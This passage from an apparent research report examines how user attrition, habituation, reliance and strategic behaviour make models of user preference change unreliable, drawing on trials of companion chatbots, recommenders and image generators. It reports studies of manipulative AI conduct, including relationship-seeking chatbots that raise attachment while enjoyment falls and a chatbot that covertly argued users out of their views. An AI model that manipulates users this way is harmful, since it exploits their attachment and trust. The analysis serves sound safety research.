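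The comparison doesn't prove that poor recommendations drove the niche listeners away. They may have been less committed to the service from the start, and some may have come back after a quiet month. To study the long run, Shashidhar and colleagues used a model in which each correct recommendation makes a group more likely to return and each mistake makes it less likely. The niche group disappears if the other group's share of the population exceeds a threshold, which depends partly on how easily the recommender can tell the groups apart. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the niche group disappeared even when the two groups started at equal size.

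The threshold can also change over time. In another simulation, it began at 53%, above the popular group's 50% share, and both groups became more active. It then fell to 49%, and the niche group began to leave. A company that checked retention only in the early period would have seen no problem. When Shashidhar and colleagues fitted their model to the music data and ran it forward, the niche group again declined, but this long-run decline is simulated, and the model assumes that nobody's taste in music changes. The study therefore provides evidence about who leaves, but not about how a listener's preferences develop.

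### How departures hide harm

In these models, people leave because the system makes mistakes about them. It is worse for a dynamics model if they leave because of how the system changes them, since their leaving then distorts the logged data on the response that the model has to learn.

Suppose 100 people start using an assistant and 30 of them respond badly, for example by coming to want constant reassurance. Over the following months, 20 of these 30 leave and everyone else stays. The company now has 80 users, of whom 10 respond badly, so the share in its data has fallen from 30% to 12.5%, even though nobody has recovered and the assistant affects people as it did before. If the company fits a model to the remaining 80 users and then signs up another 100 people like the first 100, the model will predict 12 or 13 bad responses, but 30 people will respond badly.

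In general, if a fraction *h* of users respond badly, and a fraction *s* of these and *r* of the others stay, the share among those remaining is

*h s* / (*h s* + (1 − *h*) *r*)

In the example, *h* is 0.3, *s* is one third and *r* is 1. If *s* and *r* are equal, the share stays at 30% however many people leave, so a high departure rate isn't a problem in itself. The error can also go the other way. If all 30 people who want constant reassurance stay because they have come to depend on it, and half of the other 70 leave, the share rises from 30% to 46%, and the data then overstate how often newcomers respond badly.

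Adding tenure to the model doesn't solve this, and can make the mistake more convincing. In the earlier example of an assistant with a warm style, newcomers' liking for warmth rose by 2 points a week and experienced users' by only 0.5. This gap could arise entirely because some users leave. Suppose 30 of every 100 newcomers move 5.5 points a week and the other 70 move 0.5, for an average of 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 2. If all 30 fast movers leave within two months, the remaining users average 0.5. The drop would look like people responding less as they get used to the assistant, although nobody's response has weakened.

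The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a new version that is harder to quit. If responses fade with experience, people who stay longer will soon slow to 0.5 points a week. If the fast movers were instead leaving the old version, the new one will keep some of them, and they may keep moving at 5.5 points a week. A model fitted to the old log would fail to predict this continued movement, and a policy trained for retention would be especially likely to cause it.

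### Leaving a survey and leaving a product

When researchers follow users over time, people can drop out of the study as well as the product. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, partners or mentors. About a year later, 439 of them (37%) answered again.

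Almost all of the other 743 people had left Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, where Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had recruited everyone. About 704 people, nearly 60% of the original sample, were no longer active there. Nobody knows whether they still used Character.AI, so they can't be counted as having given up on chatbots. Among the 439 who did answer, 108 had stopped. The paper describes these 108 in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. That difference would matter to a company trying to tell whether its users had lost interest or gone to a competitor.

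People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to answer the second survey. Each standard deviation of extra intensity was associated with about 37% lower odds of answering, with other characteristics held equal. Among those who did answer, however, the more intensive users were much more likely to still be using chatbots. Treating non-response as quitting would therefore suggest that heavy users tend to leave, contrary to the evidence from people who answered.

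Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a Heckman correction, a standard method from economics, to deal with the missing answers. They first used the original survey of all 1,182 people to estimate each person's chance of answering again. They then estimated how chatbot use had changed, allowing for unmeasured traits that might have affected both a person's use and their chance of answering. The method works better with a variable that predicts answering but has little to do with chatbots. Here the strongest predictor was how many tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. As they acknowledge, the method can't remove all bias from unmeasured traits.

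This correction accounts for people who left the survey, so it wasn't needed for the 108 who had stopped using the product but still answered. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept these 108 in the main analysis and set their chatbot use to zero. They then repeated the analysis with only the 331 people who had continued using the product, and reached similar conclusions.

Still, the choice of whom to count can change a simple percentage a good deal. When the 331 described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words, 173 of the descriptions (52%) mentioned companionship in the first survey and 217 (66%) did a year later. Departures can't have caused this rise, because these are the same people both times. But measured against all 439 people who answered, including those who had quit, the later figure is 49%. A company with access only to its current users would see the 66%.

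Even the first survey had missed some departures. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month, which excluded anyone who tried it and left within weeks, and half had used it for over a year. OpenAI's usage series may have a similar gap, since it leaves out people who have deleted their accounts. If OpenAI applied that rule when it restated the earlier months, its figures for July 2024 exclude users who were active then but have since deleted their accounts.

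The Character.AI study also suggests that departures may not always make a product look safer than it is. Heavier users tended to stay, and people who sustained heavier use reported somewhat lower well-being at the end of the year, even after adjusting for how they had felt at the start. If the chatbots contributed to that, the people affected would be overrepresented among the remaining users. But the study can't establish the cause. It also doesn't show whether people who fared badly were more likely to quit, because the analysis of who quit included their earlier chatbot use and personal characteristics but not changes in their well-being.

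## How do repeated use and reliance change what people want?

Even if nobody joined or left, a dynamics model could fail because people respond differently to an assistant after using it for a while. One such change is *habituation*, in which people respond less to something as they encounter it repeatedly. For example, people who see adverts all day stop noticing them. People may also come to rely on an assistant and want it more, even if they enjoy it no more than before.

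Two trials with British adults give the most detailed evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they encouraged a bond with the user. They did this by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity as it generated text, or by subtracting it. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user.

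In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person's version, whether the person would discuss emotional matters or British policy debates, and whether the model would remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

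### Enjoying a model less and missing it more

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher on engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the others had risen by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time.

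Dropout can't explain much of this, because about 91% of the people who had at least one session were still taking part at the end, and the dropout rate didn't differ between versions. So the trial shows a change within the same people. But the researchers paid participants to continue, and some might have quit an ordinary product.

Helpfulness ratings showed no such convergence, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that people get used to a model's charm but keep the same view of its usefulness. They may be right, but the two kinds of model differed in helpfulness by only 0.2 points on average, which left little room for convergence. People may also have changed how they used the scale. Each participant met only one version and may have come to judge it against what they were used to, so that a 60 in the fourth week meant something different from a 60 in the first. If so, part of the convergence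 should be modelled as a change in how people rate, which belongs in the choice model, and not as a change in their preferences.

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions of the model, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones, while people's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.70 points a week. But the rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than steadily growing attachment. A forecast that assumed sadness would keep rising by 1.92 points a week could be badly wrong.

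Two other measures suggest attachment. People who had spent the month with a relationship-seeking version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a relationship-avoiding one, after adjusting for their initial answers. Among people who had only a single session, the version made no detectable difference a month later. At the end of each trial, participants could give up some of their time to say goodbye to the model. The odds that they did so were about twice as high after a month as after one session, although Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials.

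### Why one preference variable isn't enough

In Carroll and colleagues' method for recommenders, a single preference state determines both what users pick and how much they enjoy it. Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the urge to seek it out. With the relationship-seeking models, average liking fell while sadness at parting rose, and Kirk and colleagues treat that sadness as a sign of wanting. A single preference state can't represent both changes. A developer who sees only that people keep coming back would infer that they enjoy the assistant as much as ever. A policy trained on that estimate would be rewarded for drawing people back to something they like less.

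The averages conceal a good deal of variety. Kirk and colleagues estimated a separate trend in liking and wanting for each participant and sorted people by the direction of the two trends:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

A single variable could follow the direction of the trends in both liking and wanting for about 63% of people, but would get one of them wrong for the other 37%. These percentages ignore how steep the trends were, so some of the 37% may have changed very little. Still, liking less while wanting more was more common with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used those versions instead of the relationship-avoiding ones, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

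A model fitted only to first sessions would also get the later trend wrong. It would predict a constant 11-point lead for the relationship-seeking versions, although the lead fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. It would wrongly predict that emotional conversations stay more engaging than political ones. They began 2.6 points more engaging, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session, which would leave them about 1.6 points less engaging by the twentieth. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues warn that such ratings overstate how much people will approve of a relationship-seeking model in the long run.

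Adding tenure to the model would correct these errors within the four weeks, but the trial is little guide to what happens afterwards. If both trends in engagingness continued in a straight line, the lead would vanish soon after the thirtieth session and then reverse. If people had almost finished getting used to their model, the lead would settle near 4 points. Developers can't tell from the analysis which of these to expect, because it assumed straight-line trends.

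People found the moderately relationship-seeking version the most engaging, and the most extreme one put some of them off. A model fitted only to versions milder than the moderate one could also wrongly predict that more warmth always pleases people more.

### Do other studies find a decline?

Some studies find the opposite. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. They felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more useful and competent, and became more willing to take its advice. These changes occurred whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. But five sessions may be too few to reveal habituation. At the rate in the British trial, a relationship-seeking model would have lost less than one point out of 100 by then.

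*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 1,364 people. Participants in three groups discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. People who used the affirming and neutral chatbots felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, even though the chatbots remembered nothing between conversations. These participants' other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

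The rise contrasts with the falling sense of understanding in the British trial. Kirk and colleagues used a broader measure, which included feeling connected to the model, and their participants talked to it more often, but neither study can show whether these differences explain the opposite trends. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a trend found with one chatbot and one questionnaire will hold for another.

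A trend can also reverse within a month. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 people who already used an AI companion and had them talk to a plain new chatbot once a week. On most measures, the new chatbot fell further behind people's own companions in the second week and then began to catch up. The gap in engagement, for instance, was 0.28 points in the first week, 0.70 in the second, 0.58 in the third and 0.28 in the fourth. A straight line through the first two weeks would have predicted 1.54 by the fourth. Only 84 people completed the final week, so dropouts may account for some of the recovery.

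Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. After one week and after two, the chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the players did, but after three weeks the difference was no longer detectable. A study that ended after two weeks could have given the impression of a lasting change.

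How much people use a chatbot doesn't reliably show how much they want it, especially in a paid study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with little change over four weeks. But the researchers had asked for at least five minutes a day, so the steady use mostly shows that people followed instructions. People who chose to spend more time were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot by the end, though the trial can't show whether the extra use caused the dependence or the dependence caused the extra use.

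The Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues covered a longer period and did not instruct people to keep chatting. People who used chatbots more for companionship at the start interacted with them more intensively a year later. This suggests that use leads to more use, but it too is a correlation, and a lasting need for company would produce the same pattern.

An assistant can also change what people want from one another. By the end of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Akbulut and colleagues found that people in two of their three groups became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, but they had no group without a chatbot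 for comparison. A dynamics model that tracks only what users want from the assistant would miss these changes.

### Why one conversation's effect can't be multiplied

Many experiments measure how far a chatbot changes people's views in a single conversation. An experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) suggests that multiplying that result by the number of conversations could greatly overestimate the effect of months of use.

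In one study, researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After a month, they gave some participants a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, and this continued for eight weeks. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

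The single open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. On a finer scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in an average of 1.8 or 3.0 conversations per person, depending on which side it was arguing. Multiplying 0.36 by those numbers gives a forecast of 0.65 to 1.08 standard deviations, roughly 20 to 30 times the actual effect.

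The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the two conditions also differed in openness and in how much persuasion people received. The open chatbot devoted a median of 212 words per conversation to basic income, compared with 54 for the covert one. About 40% of people in the covert group never encountered the topic. Their lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, because even among people the covert argument reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

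More covert conversations didn't produce a larger effect either. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. This may be partly because effects fade between conversations. In a side experiment on the same platform, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect fell to 0.101 after three weeks. To forecast months of use, a dynamics model needs estimates of how often a topic comes up and how quickly each effect fades, and an experiment with one conversation and one survey measures neither.

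The covert arguments also made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. These people sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they were being paid to. In an ordinary product, the people most put off by the arguments could leave, so the remaining users would differ from those who started.

### When people refuse to go without

To find out how an assistant changes people, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who don't have it. Reliance can make that comparison impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers (METR, 2026).

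In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. This time, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those METR surveyed, 30 to 50% said they left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

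Assigning tasks at random can't correct for tasks that developers withhold from the experiment, because those tasks are never assigned. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. With AI, all ten take 75 hours instead of 100, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps, the experiment will find no saving. It will still have a group of tasks done without AI, but none of the kind for which people rely on it.

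In METR's raw results, developers from the first experiment saved 18% of their time and new recruits saved 4%, but both margins of error included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

Lower pay could also explain the refusals, since METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50. From interviews and surveys, METR concluded that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause, and that lower pay probably contributed. Even if that is right, the refusals don't prove that using AI had changed what developers wanted. The tools had improved since the first experiment, so a developer with unchanged preferences could also have become less willing to give them up.

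Either way, the same problem could affect an anti-manipulation objective. Its reference trajectory may depend on how users' preferences would have developed with a plainer assistant, or with none. If the most reliant users refuse to try that alternative, the data will come mainly from people who can easily do without the assistant. The model would then have to extrapolate the reference trajectory to the people the assistant may have changed most. Even people who agree to give up the assistant are an imperfect substitute for people who never had it, because they might mind its absence more. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

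## How do users change their behaviour as they learn how the system works?

People may also change how they use a system because they understand it better, even if they want the same things from it as before. Suppose Alice discovers that her assistant can adapt recipes, so she asks for a curry without dairy instead of picking another dish from the list, as she used to. She also notices that after she orders one curry, the assistant suggests curries for the rest of the week, so she sometimes turns down a curry she would have enjoyed in order to influence what the system learns about her.

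Her preferences are the same in both cases, but the choice model no longer describes how she acts on them. Carroll and colleagues' method keeps that model fixed, so it can only attribute her new orders to a change in her preferences.

### Learning what a system can do

It is usually hard to tell whether people have learned something or now want something else. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same goal. They showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible by describing it to an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus another $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

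Jahani and colleagues ran the experiment in December 2023 and randomly gave each person either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. They scored each image by its similarity to the target, using a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and this difference grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about half the words in both groups, so the extra words probably added description rather than padding.

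To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts again on both generators. This table gives the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new generator produced 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote with the new generator. The 49% figure is less certain because it depends on comparing prompts by different people. On DALL-E 2, these longer prompts made no detectable difference, so its users had little reason to write them.

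Everyone in the experiment had the same kind of task and was randomly assigned a generator, so the longer prompts from DALL-E 3 users can't reflect a difference in taste. But a choice model that was fitted to DALL-E 2 users and linked detailed requests to a liking for detailed pictures would wrongly predict that DALL-E 3 users liked them more. Developers couldn't have corrected this error with data from before the launch, because those data would contain few prompts like the ones people later write for DALL-E 3.

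In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, without telling the participants. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2, because GPT-4 often added unwanted details or slightly changed the meaning. If a log contains only the rewritten prompts, anyone who fits a model to it could mistake the added details for things the user asked for.

The experiment lasted less than half an hour and nobody switched generators, so it doesn't show how quickly someone with months of practice on DALL-E 2 would adapt to DALL-E 3.

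### Do people keep improving?

Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of longer-term learning in a week of conversations with its assistant Claude in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself.

Experienced users might bring easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrow category of task, such as valuing a company. The gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the Claude model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use.

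Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but it also gives two other explanations for early users' higher success rate. People who signed up early may have been more technical to begin with, and those who found Claude unhelpful may have left, so that only the more successful early users remain in the data. If early adopters succeeded 75% of the time from their first day and later ones 70%, there would be a 5-point gap even if nobody ever improved. Comparing people within a task doesn't fully remove this problem, because a financial analyst and a beginner can both ask Claude to value a company. In a later report, from June 2026, Anthropic doesn't update the estimate in the main text, but it notes that the newest users bring tasks from lower-paid kinds of work, so early and late users still seem to differ.

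To separate the effect of using a system for longer from differences between people who joined at different times, researchers need to follow the same people over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, did this for 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. People's sentences became 6 to 10% longer, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2%. Across all users, these measures changed about three times as much, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The most frequent users completed more tasks than others, but they had done so since their earliest conversations.

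If Claude's users are similar, most of Anthropic's gap may come from who signed up and who stayed. But the two studies measured different things. Hicke and Tomlinson checked a sample of public chat logs by hand and found that their classifier often marked a task as incomplete because the user hadn't set one, as when someone typed only "Hi". They therefore treat completion as a rough sign of how concrete a request was.

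Their method could also miss fast learning. If someone used Copilot on 40 days, the first quarter covers ten days, so anything they learned on the first day is mostly averaged away. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) looked at individual sessions, using about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users of a free chatbot service. They separated what each person asked for from how they worded it, and found that people settled on a way of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. Phrases from people's early conversations came up again 5 to 50 times more often than would otherwise be expected.

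When people in this group moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again. Zhu and colleagues can't establish that the new model caused this, since people chose when to move. The service's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that IP addresses, which both teams used to tell people apart in this dataset, do so imprecisely. But if new models do restart the learning, a log from just before a launch could mislead developers. Most users have settled into habits by then, so the link between what they want and what they type looks stable, but the launch may change it within days.

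Hicke and Tomlinson also found that the number of different purposes and subjects in a Copilot user's conversations fell by roughly 10 to 30% between the first and last quarters. A dynamics model might record this as a narrowing of interests, but it could equally mean that people had tried Copilot on many things, learned what it did well and kept to that.

### Acting to influence what the system learns

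Alice's refusal of a curry she would have liked requires her to think ahead. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, define this kind of behaviour by comparing two sorts of user. At step *t* the system recommends an item *z*ₜ, such as a song, and the user responds with some behaviour *b*ₜ, such as skipping it or pressing "like". The user's payoff is U(*z*ₜ, *b*ₜ). A *naive* user does whatever is best at that moment:

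*b*ₜ = arg max over *b* of U(*z*ₜ, *b*)

A *strategic*, or forward-looking, user chooses a rule *q* for responding to recommendations, so as to get the highest total payoff over all *T* steps:

*q*\* = arg max over *q* of E[ U(*z*₁, *b*₁) + U(*z*₂, *b*₂) + … + U(*z*_T, *b*_T) ]

E averages over the recommendations that the user expects to receive when following *q*. These depend on *G*, the algorithm that the user believes, perhaps wrongly, is choosing the songs, because *G* picks each new song based on how the user responded to earlier ones. If *T* is 1, there are no later recommendations to influence, so the two users behave identically.

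A naive user's behaviour depends on neither *G* nor *T*, so an experimenter can test for strategic behaviour by changing what people believe about either. Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another part of it. The player picked every song at random, whatever the listener did.

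Cen and colleagues varied *T* by telling half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general public. They varied *G* before the second session by telling one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened. A third group received no such information.

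People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them an average of 11.7 times, compared with 6.4 times for people who believed that listening time mattered most. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but the ratio of these averages is closer to 1.8. The group given no information fell in between. Expecting recommendations also led people to use 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for less time.

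All participants heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, and chance decided who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that the listeners who expected them skipped through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed. A choice model that treats a skip as a sign of dislike would wrongly infer that these listeners had fussier tastes.

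### Were participants pleasing the experimenter?

If researchers tell someone that an algorithm uses likes, the person may press "like" more often because the researchers seem to want that. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Each participant heard only one account of the study's purpose, so it would have been difficult to guess that the study compared people who expected recommendations with people who didn't. People also changed behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. Those told about listening time used, on average, 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the group given no information, and those expecting recommendations clicked on other parts of the player more often. Finally, when promised recommendations, people under 35 mostly skipped more, while older people used more likes and dislikes.

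These replies are more convincing when applied to the promise of recommendations than to the information about the algorithm, because a participant trying to help might respond to a remark about listening time by concentrating on that and neglecting the "like" button. The formula for a strategic user also predicts that information about the algorithm should matter more to people who expect recommendations from it. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, a result they call surprising. Some participants may have acted out of habit, since they were used to music services that learn from them, or because they wanted to help the study.

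The motive makes little difference to a dynamics model. Groups with the same average tastes, listening to songs from the same collection, behaved differently because of a sentence or two about how the algorithm worked. A choice model fitted to one group would be inaccurate for the others. The same could happen outside the laboratory if a company or a newspaper explained the company's algorithm differently.

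Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from self-reports. After the trial, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. They had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and on average it classified 47% of people as acting strategically, 28% as not acting strategically and the rest as unclear. The 47% is a loose estimate, with a standard deviation of 19 points, and the wording of the question may have encouraged people to say yes. But some participants clearly described acting strategically. One wrote, "I may like a song but not thumbs-up the song", because they didn't want a feed full of similar artists. Another had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk.

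Interviewees in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) also described avoiding certain actions. One person without a cat said that searching for cat food for a friend was something to avoid, because the system might misinterpret the search.

People also sometimes act to influence what others see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to affect other people's feeds. For instance, campaigns have encouraged readers to engage with books by marginalised authors so that the algorithm will recommend those books more widely. A participating reader's clicks partly reflect what they want other people to read, so a choice model that attributes every click to personal taste will misjudge that reader's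 tastes.

All of these studies concern recommender systems, so they don't show whether people also hold back with assistants. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could give people similar reasons to do so. For example, someone might avoid asking about a friend's divorce so that the assistant doesn't keep returning to the subject.

### A change of taste that never happened

In an invented example, Carol uses a music app that sometimes plays her a sea shanty, which she can hear out or skip. Skipping is worth 0 to her and hearing the shanty is worth 2. The developers use Carroll and colleagues' choice model with β set to 1, which predicts that she will hear the shanty out with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. At first she behaves exactly as predicted, and the model correctly estimates that shanties are worth 2 to her.

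After a few weeks, she notices that whenever she listens to a shanty to the end, the app plays many more. She likes one a day but not ten. Suppose the extra shanties would cause her 3 units of annoyance later. She still enjoys each shanty as much as before, but the overall value to her of finishing one is now 2 − 3 = −1, so she does it only 27% of the time. This is the forward-looking user's calculation, simplified by using one number for all future effects.

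The choice model has no term for the future, so it can produce 27% only if the shanty itself is worth −1. It therefore records a 3-point fall in Carol's taste for shanties, to a mild dislike.

The error then affects the dynamics model, which estimates how preferences change. If many listeners do what Carol did, their apparent change of taste will come after weeks in which the app played them a lot of one kind of music. The model will probably learn that hearing a lot of one kind of music makes people dislike it. That may be true of some listeners, but it isn't why Carol started skipping.

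Now suppose the company launches a version that plays everyone one shanty a day, whatever they skip, and tells its users so. Carol no longer has a reason to hold back, so she goes back to listening to 88% of them to the end. The old model would predict that she would keep skipping most of them. If the developers refit it with the same choice model, it would record that her taste rose by 3 points at the launch. The log would then contain two large changes in Carol's taste, one before the launch and one caused by it, even though her taste never changed.

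Developers can't tell from Carol's skips alone which explanation is right. If she had grown tired of shanties and now valued them at −1, she would also hear out 27% of them. So would someone who valued them at 1 and expected a later cost of 2. To tell these cases apart, developers need to see what she does when her choice has no later consequences. In a private mode that the app doesn't learn from, she would hear out 88% of the shanties if she had been holding back, and 27% if she was tired of them. This works only if she believes that the app isn't learning. People may also use a private mode for different things than they use the normal mode for. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants reported using private browsing for searches that would embarrass them.

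Developers might instead look for a signal that people don't think to control, such as how fast they scroll. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) warn that users may learn of this too and adjust their scrolling. One participant in the later music trial did something similar, clicking away quickly from uninteresting items so that the algorithm wouldn't take lingering for interest.

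The 2023 paper also shows why strategic behaviour can go unnoticed until the system changes. It describes a film service that classifies every user as liking horror, comedy or everything. One user likes horror and a few comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the service classifies them as liking everything, and half of its recommendations are comedies. If they avoid the comedies, their feed is almost all horror. This suits the user better, and the service gets more clicks, so its data show no sign of a problem.

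Suppose the service then considers a new algorithm that recommends fewer films it classes as toxic. To estimate how many clicks it would lose, it consults its records, in which one user never clicks on comedies. But this user avoided comedies because of how the old algorithm would have responded, and might well click on them under the new one. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that the service can't reliably predict the loss from these records. Their proof makes Lucas's objection precise for a single user, who changes behaviour because the algorithm has changed. They assume that the user knows exactly how the algorithm works, which real users don't. They also prove that letting the service recognise more kinds of user, which would normally help it, can reduce its clicks when users are strategic. So a more flexible model isn't necessarily safer, and refitting is also difficult when users respond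 to the refitted model.

### When the system discovers an existing taste

An apparent change of taste can also come from the system learning about its users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to sleep. During the week of the campaign, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

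Luo and colleagues argue that some of these viewers had always liked videos with celebrities. The recommender had seldom shown them any, so it had little evidence of this preference. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more of these videos. On this account, the recommender's estimate of the viewers' tastes improved without any change in the tastes themselves.

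Carroll and colleagues' network can represent this possibility, because it outputs a range of possible preference states, and new evidence can narrow that range even if the user hasn't changed. But it may be impossible to tell from the log whether the user has changed. Use could also have been higher after the campaign because a week of celebrity videos had given people a taste for them. Luo and colleagues support their account with evidence on which viewers responded and how the mix of videos changed, but a newly acquired taste could produce some of the same patterns.

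The difference between the two accounts matters to a developer who wants to avoid manipulating people. If the taste already existed, the platform had been neglecting it, but if the campaign created it, the platform changed what viewers wanted while trying to get them to go to bed. To find out, the developer could wait some weeks and then show the same new celebrity videos to a random sample of viewers from both groups. Both groups should watch about equally if the taste already existed, while viewers who saw the campaign should watch more if it created the taste.

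## What happens to an anti-manipulation objective when its model is stale?

If developers use a stale model to check whether a finished policy meets a safety limit, they may approve a policy that changes people too much or block one that doesn't. If they use a stale model during training, training can favour policies that change people more than the model predicts.

### Approving the wrong policy

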